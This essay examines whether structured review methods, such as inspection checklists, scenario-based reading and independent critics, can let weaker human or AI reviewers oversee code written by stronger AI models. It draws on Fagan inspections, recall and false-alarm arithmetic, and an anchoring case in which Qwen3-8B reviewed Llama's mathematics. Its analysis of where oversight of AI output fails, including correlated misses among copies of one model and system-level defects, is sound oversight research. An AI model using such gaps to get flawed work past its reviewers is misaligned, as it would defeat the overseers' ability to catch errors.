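# Can structured review let weaker reviewers oversee stronger AI models?

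## What reviewing work better than one's own requires

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use. The practice developed when writing code was slow enough for one programmer to keep up with what another produced. AI coding agents, which are models that plan, write and test code with little human help, now produce code faster than people can review it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the changes people submitted at Meta more than doubled in length within a year. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes, and AI agents were responsible for over 80% of that increase. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

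*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study of 718 firms by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, also found that agents raised coding productivity but made review the bottleneck. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives figures from the study's November revision, which covers 655 firms. Submitted changes rose 35.7%, the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%, and bug reports did not change significantly. So reviewers at these firms seem to be putting in more effort rather than approving changes carelessly, though Woodruff concedes that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that half of the changes that agents submitted received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of those that people submitted.

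Volume is only part of the difficulty, because some of the work is also better than its reader could have produced. The newsletter writer Gergely, in *New trend*, puts in January 2026 the point at which models began to write "more and better code at most companies". Maja Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes what this is like from the inside. Several times OpenAI's code-reviewing model made a comment that Trębacz took to be wrong, and only after an hour of digging did it turn out that the model was right. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers that Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports, 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. (A vendor of AI review sponsored the survey.)

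People disagree sharply about whether humans should review code written by AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes two extremes. The company StrongDM forbids humans to review its agents' code, while guidelines from Debian, an operating-system project, and OWASP, a software-security foundation, require human review of every change. Structured review falls between these positions. It keeps a reviewer, who can be less capable than the author, and tries to make up the difference with a checklist, a narrow set of criteria or a division of labour. It is attractive partly because of its cost, and partly because nothing stronger exists to review the strongest model, so any outside check on that model has to come from something weaker.

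### From Fagan's inspections to AI reviewers

Michael Fagan of IBM described inspection, the procedure from which modern code review descends, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). An inspection is a planned reading of a document or program, without running it, to find defects. A defect is anything that would make the work fail its purpose. Fagan's definition included any departure from the specification, so a program that runs perfectly but does the wrong thing is defective.

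An inspection starts with planning, when someone checks that the material is ready and picks a team of about four. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, put this step first, while Fagan did not number it and began with an overview, in which the author explains the work to the team. Each member then prepares alone, using a list of the error types that recent inspections found most often and a checklist of clues to them. The questions are simple, such as whether all constants are defined or whether a branch tests the right variable.

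The team then meets for at most two hours, because Fagan had seen detection fall off after that. One member, usually the programmer responsible for the code, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic at about 150 lines of code an hour. The others interrupt when they see a defect, the moderator notes its type and severity, and the reading continues. The author fixes the defects afterwards, in the rework, and nobody tries to fix them during the meeting. At follow-up, the moderator confirms that every item has been dealt with. If the rework changed more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspects it again.

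Fagan wrote that the moderator had to be a competent programmer but did not need to be an expert on the program under review, and should preferably come from an unrelated project. He did not think competence was enough, because "people have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively".

Fagan expected the meeting to find most of the defects, but Porter and colleagues cite later studies in which reviewers found most of them beforehand, reading alone. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, see the meeting mainly as a place to merge the reviewers' lists, throw out false positives and record the remaining defects. If reviewers find most defects while reading alone, the result depends mostly on what they bring to that reading, such as skill or instructions. An AI model that reads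 alone may therefore lose little by skipping the meeting.

The meetings also took a lot of time. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections stretched one release of AT&T's telephone-switch software from 60 weeks to 70. Companies moved to a lighter process, in which the reviewer reads the changed lines on a screen when convenient and types comments beside them. According to the textbook chapter *Modern Code Review*, more than three quarters of changes at Google have a single reviewer, and the median change is 24 lines long. The chapter also reports that only 14% to 25% of review comments point out functional defects. Most of the rest concern readability and maintenance. To gain speed, companies gave up mainly the structure of inspections, which had assigned roles, planned reading and an exclusive focus on finding errors.

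AI reviewers now work inside this lighter process. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that reads nearly every change at the company, and the share of changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That increase gives little indication of how many defects the reviews missed. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up, though 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards design and intent.

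### Weaker, stronger, and when judging is easier

"Weaker" and "stronger" need definitions that do not depend on the review. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) defines the stronger of two models as the one that is more accurate when each answers the same questions alone, and the capability gap as the difference between their scores. These labels apply to one kind of task at a time. A model can be stronger at mathematics and weaker at code, and a person who could not have written a program may still know better than its author what the program is for.

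A weaker reviewer might be able to review stronger work because judging work is often easier than producing it. Multiplying two proposed prime factors to check them is much faster than finding the factors of a large number. Someone who could not write a sorting routine can still see that its output is out of order. In cases like these, a quick test takes less skill than the work did, and one failure is enough to reject the work.

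Accepting work is harder because the reviewer has to be satisfied that no defect remains, and no single observation settles that outside special cases, such as a proof that a computer can check line by line. The advantage also shrinks when the natural way to check an answer is to do the task again. Zhang and Shrestha give an example that asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Such numbers are the squares of primes, and there are 11 primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker model, listed the primes only as far as 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when working alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it worked out the right upper bound but then copied the list that stops at 29 and answered 10. This is anchoring, a reviewer's tendency to follow the answer it has been shown even where it would have done better alone. Lack of ability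 cannot explain the error, since Qwen was the stronger model and had already solved the problem.

To notice that something is missing, a reviewer needs an idea of what should be there. In an insurance program that Fagan describes, about half of the errors that inspectors found were logic errors, and most of those were things missing rather than things wrong. Trębacz adds that a reviewing model often lacks information about the developers' intentions and the full environment in which the code will run, so it has to guess. People have the same trouble. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade its model's review comments found it hard to say whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own.

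### Measuring a review

Recall is the share of existing defects that a review finds. Fagan called it error detection efficiency and reported 82% for the insurance program, where inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and testing found 8 more. Laitenberger and colleagues mention claims of 50% to 90% for inspection in general. Nobody knows how many defects a real program holds, so the total includes only those found during review or later, and recall looks too high if others were never found. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting defects themselves or by choosing tasks that a program can grade.

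High recall by itself is easy to achieve, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. Hence the need for a second number, the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound work that a review wrongly rejects. Youden's J, named after the statistician William Youden, combines the two:

J = recall − false alarm rate

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rejects work at random scores 0 on average, no matter how much it rejects, because it rejects sound and defective work at the same rate.

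Suppose 100 changes arrive and 10 are wrong. The reviewer has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so J is 0.5.

| | Stopped | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound changes | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Before the review, 10% of the changes were wrong. Among the 85 the reviewer accepts, 4 are wrong, or 4.7%. However, 9 of the 15 changes the reviewer stops are correct.

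J does not depend on how common defects are, so it is useful for comparing reviewers but a poor guide to what using one will be like. If only 1 change in 100 is wrong, the same reviewer stops 6 wrong changes and 99 sound ones out of 1,000. A developer who sees about 16 false alarms for every real defect may well stop reading the reviewer's warnings.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. Meta scores each change for the risk that it will cause an incident in live use, and Adams and colleagues describe an example setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If incidents are rare, nearly every flagged change is sound, so the false alarm rate is also close to 10%. Lowering the threshold catches more of the changes that cause incidents but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Trębacz saw the same tradeoff with GPT-5. When asked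 for every possible issue in a change, it reports many that are wrong or not worth fixing, but when asked only for serious bugs it is sure of, it misses more.

### What would count as adequate

At a minimum, a review should be better than no review. In the example above, the accepted work contains fewer than half as many wrong changes per hundred as before review. The reviewer therefore meets this standard, at least if we count defects and ignore delay.

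A harder standard is that the reviewed answers be more accurate than those of the stronger model working alone. Zhang and Shrestha show that review can improve greatly on the author's answers and still fall short of this standard. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy rose 33.2 points above Llama's own, but Qwen3-8B answering the questions by itself was 6.4 points more accurate than the reviewed answers. Most of the apparent benefit of checking came from a better model supplying answers it could already produce, and some of those were lost in review. When the weaker model reviews, the author is the stronger model, so both standards require the final answers to be more accurate than the author's originals. A weak reviewer fails both if it changes too many right answers to wrong ones.

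Anyone who has to release the work needs a review that lets few enough serious defects through without raising too many false alarms. Four wrong changes in 85 may be tolerable if they are misaligned buttons but intolerable if one of them deletes customer records. Trębacz's condition for a single comment is that the damage it can be expected to prevent should exceed the effort of checking it plus the harm done if it is wrong. If checking an alarm takes an hour, the reviewer in the table requires 15 hours of checking to find 6 defects, or 2.5 hours per defect. With only 1 change in 100 wrong, that rises to 17.5 hours per defect, which could still be worthwhile for a payment system but is hard to justify for an internal dashboard.

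### Where opinion divides

Three views compete on whether structure can bring a weaker reviewer up to any of these standards. On the instructions view, much of an expert reviewer's skill is knowing what to look for and in what order, and a less able reviewer can use that knowledge once someone has written it down. On the ability view, instructions can direct a weaker reviewer's attention, but it will still miss defects it doesn't understand well enough to recognise. On the system-knowledge view, reviewers tend to lack knowledge of how the parts of a system fit together and what they are for, and splitting a review into narrow pieces deprives even able reviewers of it.

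Experiments can address most of this disagreement. If the instructions view is right, reviewers given a good reading technique (instructions on what to look for and how to read the work) should find more problems than reviewers using their own judgement, and the least able should gain the most. AI judges should also become more accurate when they use a checklist or a rubric (a list of separately scored criteria). If the ability view is right, the weakest reviewers would gain less, and reviews would do more harm as the capability gap widens.

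The system-knowledge view and the instructions view differ over dividing the work among reviewers with separate roles. Such reviewers might find different defects and so cover more together, or they might all miss the same system-level defects, which lie between the parts or in something nobody wrote. In current practice, reviewers usually know the system already. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. This fits the system-knowledge view, but it may simply reflect company rules, since some companies, including Google, require the owners of a piece of code to approve any change to it.

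## The case that written instructions can replace expertise

People who think written instructions can replace expertise point out that even able reviewers often do a poor job, and they blame the task. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how software design reviews usually went at the time. The designers sent out a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead. The reviewers, many of them administrators with no training in software, read what they could, which was often very little. Then everyone met for a presentation and a discussion. No individual reviewer was clearly responsible for any part of the design, so no part got a close look. Specialists in one aspect had to judge the whole system, and reviewers who felt lost or intimidated could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

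Better reviewers would not fix most of this. An expert who receives a thousand pages and no particular task will probably skim them too.

### Questions that make the reviewer use the document

Parnas and Weiss proposed active design reviews, in which the designers write questionnaires and each reviewer must answer one by working with the design document. They developed the method while redesigning the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. For each part of that software, the design document described the functions that other programmers could call and separately listed the assumptions behind them, such as what a device on the aircraft can be relied on to do.

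One question on the form was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer it, a reviewer has to find the assumptions and think about whether they are enough. If the question had only been whether an assumption justifies the function, a reviewer could have said yes without opening the document.

Questions of this kind can also reveal omissions, which reviewers otherwise find hard to notice. One function in the flight software reports whether the system is in a given mode, and the listed assumptions include that mode changes are instantaneous. If the designers had left that assumption out, a reviewer looking for the basis of the function should have wondered what it would report halfway through a change. Noticing this takes care and logic but little knowledge of aircraft. The document describes the same design twice, in different forms, and the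 reviewer looks for disagreements between the two versions.

Parnas and Weiss had programmers who knew avionics in general compare the functions with the assumptions, and wrote that not knowing the specific devices might be an advantage. Presumably a reader who knows the device fills gaps from memory without noticing them. The people who checked whether the assumptions would hold for a replacement device had to know such devices well but did not need to be programmers.

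They say that the method found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts, so the only support for this is the inventors' own testimony. They also still relied on expertise. They matched each reviewer's expertise to a narrow task, and the designers, who knew the system best, put their own knowledge into the questions. Their work therefore supports the claim that instructions can supply some of the expertise that a review would otherwise need from the reviewer.

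Later writers made the claim more boldly. Laitenberger, Atkinson and El Emam (2000), in *Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects*, point out that companies assume their inspectors know how to read a document for defects, although hardly any course teaches it. Unstructured reading then depends entirely on the reader's experience. They argue that good support during reading "can compensate for the lack of reading skills". If so, beginners should need more support than experts. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, mentions early signs that detailed instructions helped inexperienced inspectors and hindered experienced ones.

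### Specific and distinct duties

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, applied the complaint about vague tasks to teams. They hypothesized that when all reviewers have the same general duty, several find the same defects while parts of the document get no attention. If each reviewer instead follows a systematic procedure with a different, specific target, the team should cover more of the document, duplicate less work and find more defects for the same effort.

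Laitenberger and colleagues agree that such teams should find more, but they show that the reduced duplication is not the reason. Their model has two reviewers who work independently. With a checklist, each finds any given defect with probability P. With separate scenarios, each finds the defects in their own target area with a higher probability H and all others with a lower probability L. The two target areas together contain every defect, so each defect has one reader who is looking for it and one who is not. The pair misses a defect only if both readers miss it:

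Share found with scenarios = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − L)

Share found with a checklist = 1 − (1 − P)²

The probability that both readers find the same defect is H × L in one case and P² in the other. The table uses values from their simulations, with P = 0.5.

| Reading | H | L | Found by the pair | Found by both readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Scenarios, mild focus | 0.8 | 0.46 | 89% | 37% |
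| Scenarios, strong focus | 0.8 | 0.12 | 82% | 10% |
| Scenarios, weak gain | 0.6 | 0.10 | 64% | 6% |

The pair that finds the most defects also duplicates more work than the checklist pair, and the pair with the least duplication finds the fewest. So a manager learns little about whether the division worked from seeing two reviewers report different defects. Its success depends on how much the instructions improve each reviewer's performance inside the target area, compared with how much they worsen it elsewhere.

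Specific and distinct duties help weak reviewers only if the instructions raise H. If a reader cannot recognise the targeted defects even when told to look for them, H stays at 0.5. If L then falls to 0.1, the pair finds 55% of the defects, compared with the 75% it would have found with a shared checklist.

### What is wrong with checklists

A checklist is the simplest form of written help. Laitenberger and colleagues gave developers at Bosch Telecom a checklist of 27 questions, few enough to fit on a page, grouped by where to look, such as data declarations, comparisons or memory. Some questions take almost no skill to answer, such as whether the programmer declared every variable before using it. Others, such as "Are all constants used correctly?", help little unless the reviewer already knows what correct use is.

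Scenario-based reading grew out of dissatisfaction with such checklists. A perspective-based scenario has an introduction that explains whose interests the reader represents, instructions for going through the document and extracting information, and a few questions to answer along the way. Laitenberger and colleagues name four weaknesses of checklists, and a scenario at least partly addresses each.

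Checklist questions usually come from defects that the company or a textbook author has seen before, so readers don't look for kinds of defect that nobody has recorded. The writer of a scenario starts with what a tester or designer needs from the document, which can lead the reader to an unfamiliar kind of defect. Scenarios only partly solve the problem, because their writers are also advised to consult records of past defects when choosing questions.

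Checklists also tend to be long and seldom explain how to answer each question. A scenario gives the instructions first, and its writer should include only questions that readers can answer using what they learned by following them. This rule may be the most valuable part of the method for a weak reviewer, because it makes the writer think about what the reader will be able to answer.

A reader who ticks off a 27-item checklist leaves no record of the analysis, so nobody can repeat it and the result depends heavily on who did it. Scenario readers have to write down their analysis as they go. A colleague can see from a tester's test cases which parts of the program they cover.

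The last complaint is that a checklist makes every reader go through the whole document, where unnecessary detail can overwhelm them. A scenario limits each reader to what matters to one kind of user or one class of defect. The drawback is the drop from P to L in the model above.

### How the other techniques work

Porter, Votta and Basili wrote scenarios for finding particular classes of defect in requirements documents, which state what a system must do. The documents used a formal notation for control systems that react to events. According to Basili, Green and colleagues in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, one scenario covered inconsistent data types, another safety properties, and another ambiguous or missing information. Each reader gets questions about a single class. A reader with the data-type scenario might note the type and unit of every quantity and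 check for inconsistencies between parts of the document, while a colleague checks the safety rules.

Perspective-based reading assigns each reader the role of someone who will use the document. In the version that Basili and colleagues describe, a reader in the tester's role designs a set of tests, one in the developer's role drafts a high-level design, and one in the user's role writes a user's manual. Each reader finds defects by trying to use the document for its real purpose and noticing where the attempt fails.

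In the tester's procedure, the reader takes the requirements one at a time, makes up a test that would show whether the finished program meets each one, and asks five questions. Is there enough information to write the test? Would some other requirement call for a similar test with a contradictory result? Will the test give the right value in the right units? Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently? Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the reader knows about the application? The second question is clever because it helps the reader find conflicts between requirements that may be ten pages apart. A reader going from top to bottom could easily miss such a conflict, but here the two tests end up next to each other in the reader's notes.

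Laitenberger and colleagues used two roles to review program code at Bosch, a tester and a code analyst. Both first draw a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which others, then start reading with the functions that call no others. The tester writes test cases that exercise every branch and loop, works through the code by hand with those inputs, and compares the results with the specification. The code analyst works out what each function does, writes a description of it, and compares that with the specification.

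The analyst's procedure comes from an older technique called reading by stepwise abstraction, which originated in Linger, Mills and Witt's *Structured Programming* (1979). As Basili and Selby (1985) define it in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, the reader finds the smallest self-contained pieces of the program, determines what each one does, and combines these descriptions until a single statement covers the whole program. The reader only then compares that statement with what the program was supposed to do. The order probably matters, because a reader who has just been told what a piece of code is for will tend to see it doing that. Stepwise abstraction may therefore protect against anchoring, at least for readers who can keep the specification out of their minds until the end.

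Usage-based reading, by contrast, aims to find the defects that matter most to users. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin, in *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, object that most techniques treat all defects as equally important. Their reader receives a set of use cases, which describe how someone uses the system to get something done. Users or their representatives have ranked these by importance, for example by comparing them in pairs. The reader skims all the documents, then traces the top use case through the design, checking each step against the requirements and reporting whatever doesn't fit. The reader repeats this with the next use case until the list or the time runs out. In a variant, each use case gets a set amount of time, usually more for the important ones.

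Their experiment uses a system for managing taxis. A defect that prevents the operator from logging in is critical, while one that prevents logging out is less so, so a reader with limited time should check logging in first. Thelin and colleagues contrast this approach with the user's role in perspective-based reading, where the reader has to write the use cases. Supplying them in advance saves the reader that work but adds material to read. Erlansson, Thelin and Höst (2002), in *Usage-Based Reading for Inspections of Software Requirements*, suspect that ten extra pages of use cases overloaded the students in their own experiment, where the technique did no better than a short checklist.

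### From a vague question to a procedure

To illustrate the difference between a question and a procedure, suppose a function must average temperature readings from several sensors. Its specification is: "Return the average of the valid readings. A reading of −1 means that the sensor failed, so leave it out. If no reading is valid, return −1."

```
def average(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
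    for r in readings:
        if r != -1:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

A reviewer using the Bosch checklist reaches the question "Are all constants used correctly?" and looks for constants in the code. The zeros are fine as starting values. The −1 marks a failed sensor, as the specification requires, and the code skips those readings, so the reviewer answers yes.

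The same concern, written as a procedure for a tester, might go like this:

1. For each sentence of the specification, write down an input to which that sentence applies.
2. Write down the output that the specification requires for it.
3. Go through the code line by line with that input, keeping track of the value of every variable, and compare the result with the required output.

| Sentence | Input | Required output | Result of the code |
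|---|---|---|---|
| Average the valid readings | 20, 22 | 21 | 42 / 2 = 21 |
| Leave out failed sensors | 20, −1 | 20 | 20 / 1 = 20 |
| If none is valid, return −1 | −1, −1 | −1 | 0 / 0, so the program crashes |

The specification uses −1 for two purposes, but the code uses it for only one. The defect is a missing line, so nothing on the page looks wrong. A reader who is patient enough to complete the third row can find the defect without special talent.

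The wording of the procedure matters a good deal, though. If the instructions had only required the reader to exercise every branch and loop, the second row would have been enough, because it takes the code through the loop and down both branches. The code gives the right answer for that row, so the reader could have stopped there without finding the defect. The reader finds it because the instructions require a test for every sentence of the specification. Stepwise abstraction would also expose the defect. The reader would conclude that the function divides the sum of the readings other than −1 by their number, then check the specification and find that nothing in the code matches its third sentence.

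There is another defect that none of this catches. If the sensors are outdoors and measure in degrees Celsius, −1 is an ordinary winter temperature, and the function discards good data. Comparing the code with the specification doesn't reveal the problem, because the two agree. Basili and colleagues do have their tester ask whether a requirement makes sense given what the tester knows about the application. A tester who knows where the sensors are would probably spot the problem then. The instructions can prompt the question, but the tester still needs that knowledge to answer it.

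### The same argument for AI reviewers

An AI model can follow these procedures with almost no changes, since they are already written text. Tedium is probably one of the main reasons people skip repetitive steps such as filling in tables, and it doesn't deter a model.

A weak model asked whether a 2,000-line code change is safe to release may do little better than guess. It is much easier to check whether one function returns −1 when every sensor has failed. If someone can replace the hard question with a set of easy ones, chosen so that satisfactory answers to all of them mean the change is sound, then a model that can answer the easy ones can review a change it could never have written.

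The mathematics problem from Zhang and Shrestha, in which the reviewing model copied a list of primes that left out 31, shows how this might work. Asking a model whether a solution is correct resembles the yes-or-no question that Parnas and Weiss rejected, because the model can agree without doing any work. Asking it to list the primes up to 31, without showing it the proposed solution, would make it do the step that contains the error. Comparing the two short lists would then reveal the missing prime.

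Linger and colleagues made an argument of this form about writing programs. They believed that "ordinary programmers, with ordinary care" could learn to write programs without errors by treating them as mathematical objects, with rules for combining small pieces, rather than by trying harder. With discipline, they thought, a programmer could get a fifty-line program right at the first attempt nine times in ten. A thousand-line program would then take twenty such steps, of which about two would need correcting. The chance that all twenty are right is only 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. But working in small steps confines each error to fifty lines, where someone of ordinary ability has a fair chance of finding it.

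The other half of the argument is that refuting one claim takes less work than producing the whole. A critic of the averaging function needs only one list of readings for which it fails. Anyone can then run the function on that list and see it crash, without trusting the critic's judgement or understanding how the critic thought of the list.

This matters because splitting a review into many small questions multiplies false alarms. Suppose a review has 20 questions, and on sound work the model wrongly objects on 2% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false objection is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so a third of the sound work would fail the review. If the model has to support every objection with an input on which the program fails, most of these false alarms should disappear, because running the program shows whether it fails. The remaining ones are cases where the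 model misread the specification and expected the wrong output.

When there is no program to run, as with a legal analysis or a design document, a second reviewer can examine each objection separately. If that reviewer also errs 2% of the time, independently of the first, the false alarm rate for the whole review drops from 33% to about 0.8%. Recall also falls, because if each reviewer recognises a real defect 90% of the time, both recognise it only 81% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic for two copies of the same model, since they are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way.

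Accepting work remains harder, since a critic who finds nothing may have examined the wrong claims. In a structured review, the list of questions determines which claims get checked, so the review can be no more complete than the list. In the reviews that Parnas and Weiss ran, the designers wrote the questions. If AI developers copied this, the stronger model would write the questions about its own work, and would be unlikely to include one about something it had overlooked. A person or the weaker model could write them instead, but would need much of the understanding that the questions were meant to replace. Parnas and Weiss knew their lists might have gaps, so they also asked a few people to review the design as a whole.

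## The case that ability, or knowledge of the whole system, sets the limit

The view that ability limits review starts from the fact that a reviewer can look straight at a defect and not see it. *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews* (Sauer et al., 2000) proposes a theory for others to test, in which individual expertise at the task is the main driver of review performance. Basili (1997), one of the inventors of reading techniques, concedes some of this. He defines a technique as a series of steps that produces a desired effect, and adds that it "requires skill".

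### Looking and recognising

A simple model makes the argument easier to examine:

Chance of finding a defect = chance of looking in the right place × chance of recognising it there

Suppose a checklist raises the chance of looking in the right place from 0.5 to 0.9, whoever uses it. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Chance of recognising | Recall without checklist | Recall with checklist |
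|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Both reviewers improve by the same proportion, but the gap between them widens from 30 to 54 percentage points. Even if a checklist led the weak reviewer to every defect, that reviewer's recall would be only 20%, half of what the able reviewer achieves without help.

Adding more weak reviewers helps only if they recognise different defects. If each reviewer has an independent 0.2 chance of recognising any given defect, seven of them with checklists will find 1 − 0.82⁷, or 75%, of the defects, which is more than the able reviewer finds. If they all recognise the same fifth of the defects, even a thousand of them will find only 20%. Copies of a single AI model are the cheapest reviewers to add, but they are probably closer to the second case.

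The model also assumes that both reviewers are equally bad at looking in the right place. Suppose instead that a novice looks in the right place 30% of the time and recognises 60% of the defects there, while an expert scores 80% on both. A checklist that gets each of them to look in the right place 90% of the time raises the share of defects found from 18% to 54% for the novice and from 64% to 72% for the expert. So the model by itself doesn't favour the ability view. The dispute is over whether weak reviewers fall short in looking or in recognising, and only experiments can settle that. Wong and Wilson (2003), in *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?*, found that experience helped students a little and training in review made no significant difference, which gives some support to the ability view.

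Developers who write about AI code seem to hold a similar view. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* assembles their arguments into a causal theory, in which most paths run through the reviewer's attention and skill. AI-written code causes trouble with both. Its polish makes people read less carefully. It also often arrives without any record of why it was written that way, so even a reviewer who reads every line may have nothing to judge it against. These are opinions from blogs and Reddit threads, but they suggest that a checklist would address only part of the problem.

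### Whether a procedure can improve recognition

Defenders of the instructions view can reasonably reply that a procedure can raise the chance of recognising a defect as well as the chance of looking at it. In the averaging function, the reader only had to notice that the program divided by zero, not that a line was missing. *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* (2003) describes two more procedures that could have this effect, one similar to stepwise abstraction and one based on use cases.

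If tracing, computing and testing raised the weak reviewer's chance of recognising a defect from 0.2 to 0.6, the weak reviewer's recall with the checklist would be 0.54, higher than the able reviewer's 0.40 without one.

Defenders of the ability view can answer that, even with the procedure, somebody still has to work out what the correct output is. This is trivial for the average of 20 and 22, but for a tax calculation it may take nearly as much understanding as writing the program did. The procedure therefore substitutes for understanding where correct behaviour is easy to state and a computer can run the test, and it helps much less elsewhere.

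### Replacing the human reviewer

If ability sets the limit, it makes sense to use the most capable reviewer. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that an AI agent is now the most capable reviewer for most code changes, and that human review of those changes should no longer be mandatory. It is a position paper with no new data.

Monperrus argues first that agents can serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge among the team, more cheaply than people can. A person reads the changed lines on a screen, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of each function. Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance and cannot keep pace. The code reads well, and its subtle errors may appear only when someone runs all the tests or traces how data moves through the program, so people approve whatever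 looks right. Monperrus proposes that several independent agents examine each change, and that people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and code that the law requires a named person to answer for.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. The best scores on it rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but fixing a reported problem is a different task from finding an unreported one. On review in general, the paper relies on two studies, which it summarises as showing that agents find the same categories of defect as people and often write comments of comparable quality. Commenters on the forum Hacker News, most of them scathing, objected that "comparable" doesn't mean "superior".

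One of them also asked whether the extra changes were worth making, since a team could just produce fewer. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the firm GitClear that give some reason to ask this. Daily AI users produced about four times as much raw output as non-users, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier.

The most sympathetic reply is Crosley's *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*. Crosley already runs such a pipeline, in which separate agents check correctness, conventions and security before an independent model looks for flaws in the work. Crosley agrees that agents now inspect code better than people, but disagrees with Monperrus that people are needed only for a small set of exceptions. Agents check work against the specification they receive, so Crosley argues that somebody has to decide what the specification should be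 and answer for the result on every change that matters.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu also favors dropping human review, but for a different reason. The best software quality Luu has seen came from a process with heavy testing and no review. Luu admits to a bias, having spent ten years at a company that worked this way. If Luu is right, a reviewer's ability may matter less than either side supposes, at least for software that a team can test thoroughly.

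Monperrus's proposal doesn't solve the problem of reviewing the strongest model, because the reviewing agent can at best equal the model it reviews. Requiring several agents to agree helps if they miss different defects. Monperrus concedes that a model family may miss in review the same weaknesses it tends to write, and lists correlated failures between agents as a research topic in a longer draft.

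Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change fits the long-term design of a system. Monperrus answers that reviews of individual changes never did this well, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are the right place for it. That may be so, but Monperrus thereby concedes the main point of the system-knowledge view, that somebody has to examine the whole system.

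### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Safety engineers have long argued that a system can fail even when every part of it works. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which calls safety "a system property, not a component property". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) discusses two conditions, taken from the sociologist Charles Perrow, that make such failures likely. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily follow. The other is tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly changes others. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) describes a similar failure in AI-written code, where each line is plausible but the whole doesn't meet the intent of its specification.

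System-level defects come in several classes. To illustrate them, suppose a fruit grower's frost alarm uses the averaging function, now with its missing line added. The sensors report whole degrees Celsius, and the alarm should sound when the average falls below 2°C.

| Class | Example | Why the parts look sound |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched interface | The function returns −1 because every sensor has failed. The alarm takes this for a temperature and sounds. | Each part follows its own specification. |
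| Logic spread over several files | One file mutes the alarm for the night, another unmutes it at eight, and a third restores the last settings after a power cut. If the power is off at eight, the alarm stays muted. | Each file performs its own step correctly. |
| Omission | Nobody wrote code to tell the grower that the sensors have failed. | There is no file for a reviewer to find fault with. |
| Shared false assumption | Every part treats −1 as the sign of a failed sensor, so the alarm stays silent on a night of exactly −1 degrees. | The parts agree with each other. |
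| Combined effect | Every alarm in the valley calls the same telephone service in the same minute and overloads it. | A single call is harmless. |

A programmer who fixes the mismatched interface could easily introduce the shared false assumption. The alarm would then treat −1 exactly as the function does, and a reviewer comparing the two would find no mismatch.

Reviewers need different kinds of knowledge to find these defects. A reviewer with both specifications open could spot the mismatch, and one with a list of what the grower needs could spot the omission. A reviewer has to follow one setting through three files to find the muting defect. *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* reports that working out specifications from code seemed to help with such scattered logic. The shared false assumption is the winter-temperature problem again. An AI reviewer was trained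 on plenty of text about winter, but it may accept the convention for the same reason the author did.

Much of what a reviewer would need to know isn't documented. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that a team's understanding of its system, including where the boundaries lie and why, is "rarely written down in one place". People used to acquire this understanding partly because changes took time. A programmer who wanted to change another team's storage code had to read it and ask questions, and both sides learned whether they still agreed. An agent that makes the change in ten minutes skips this process, and a reviewer who receives one file and a list of questions misses it too.

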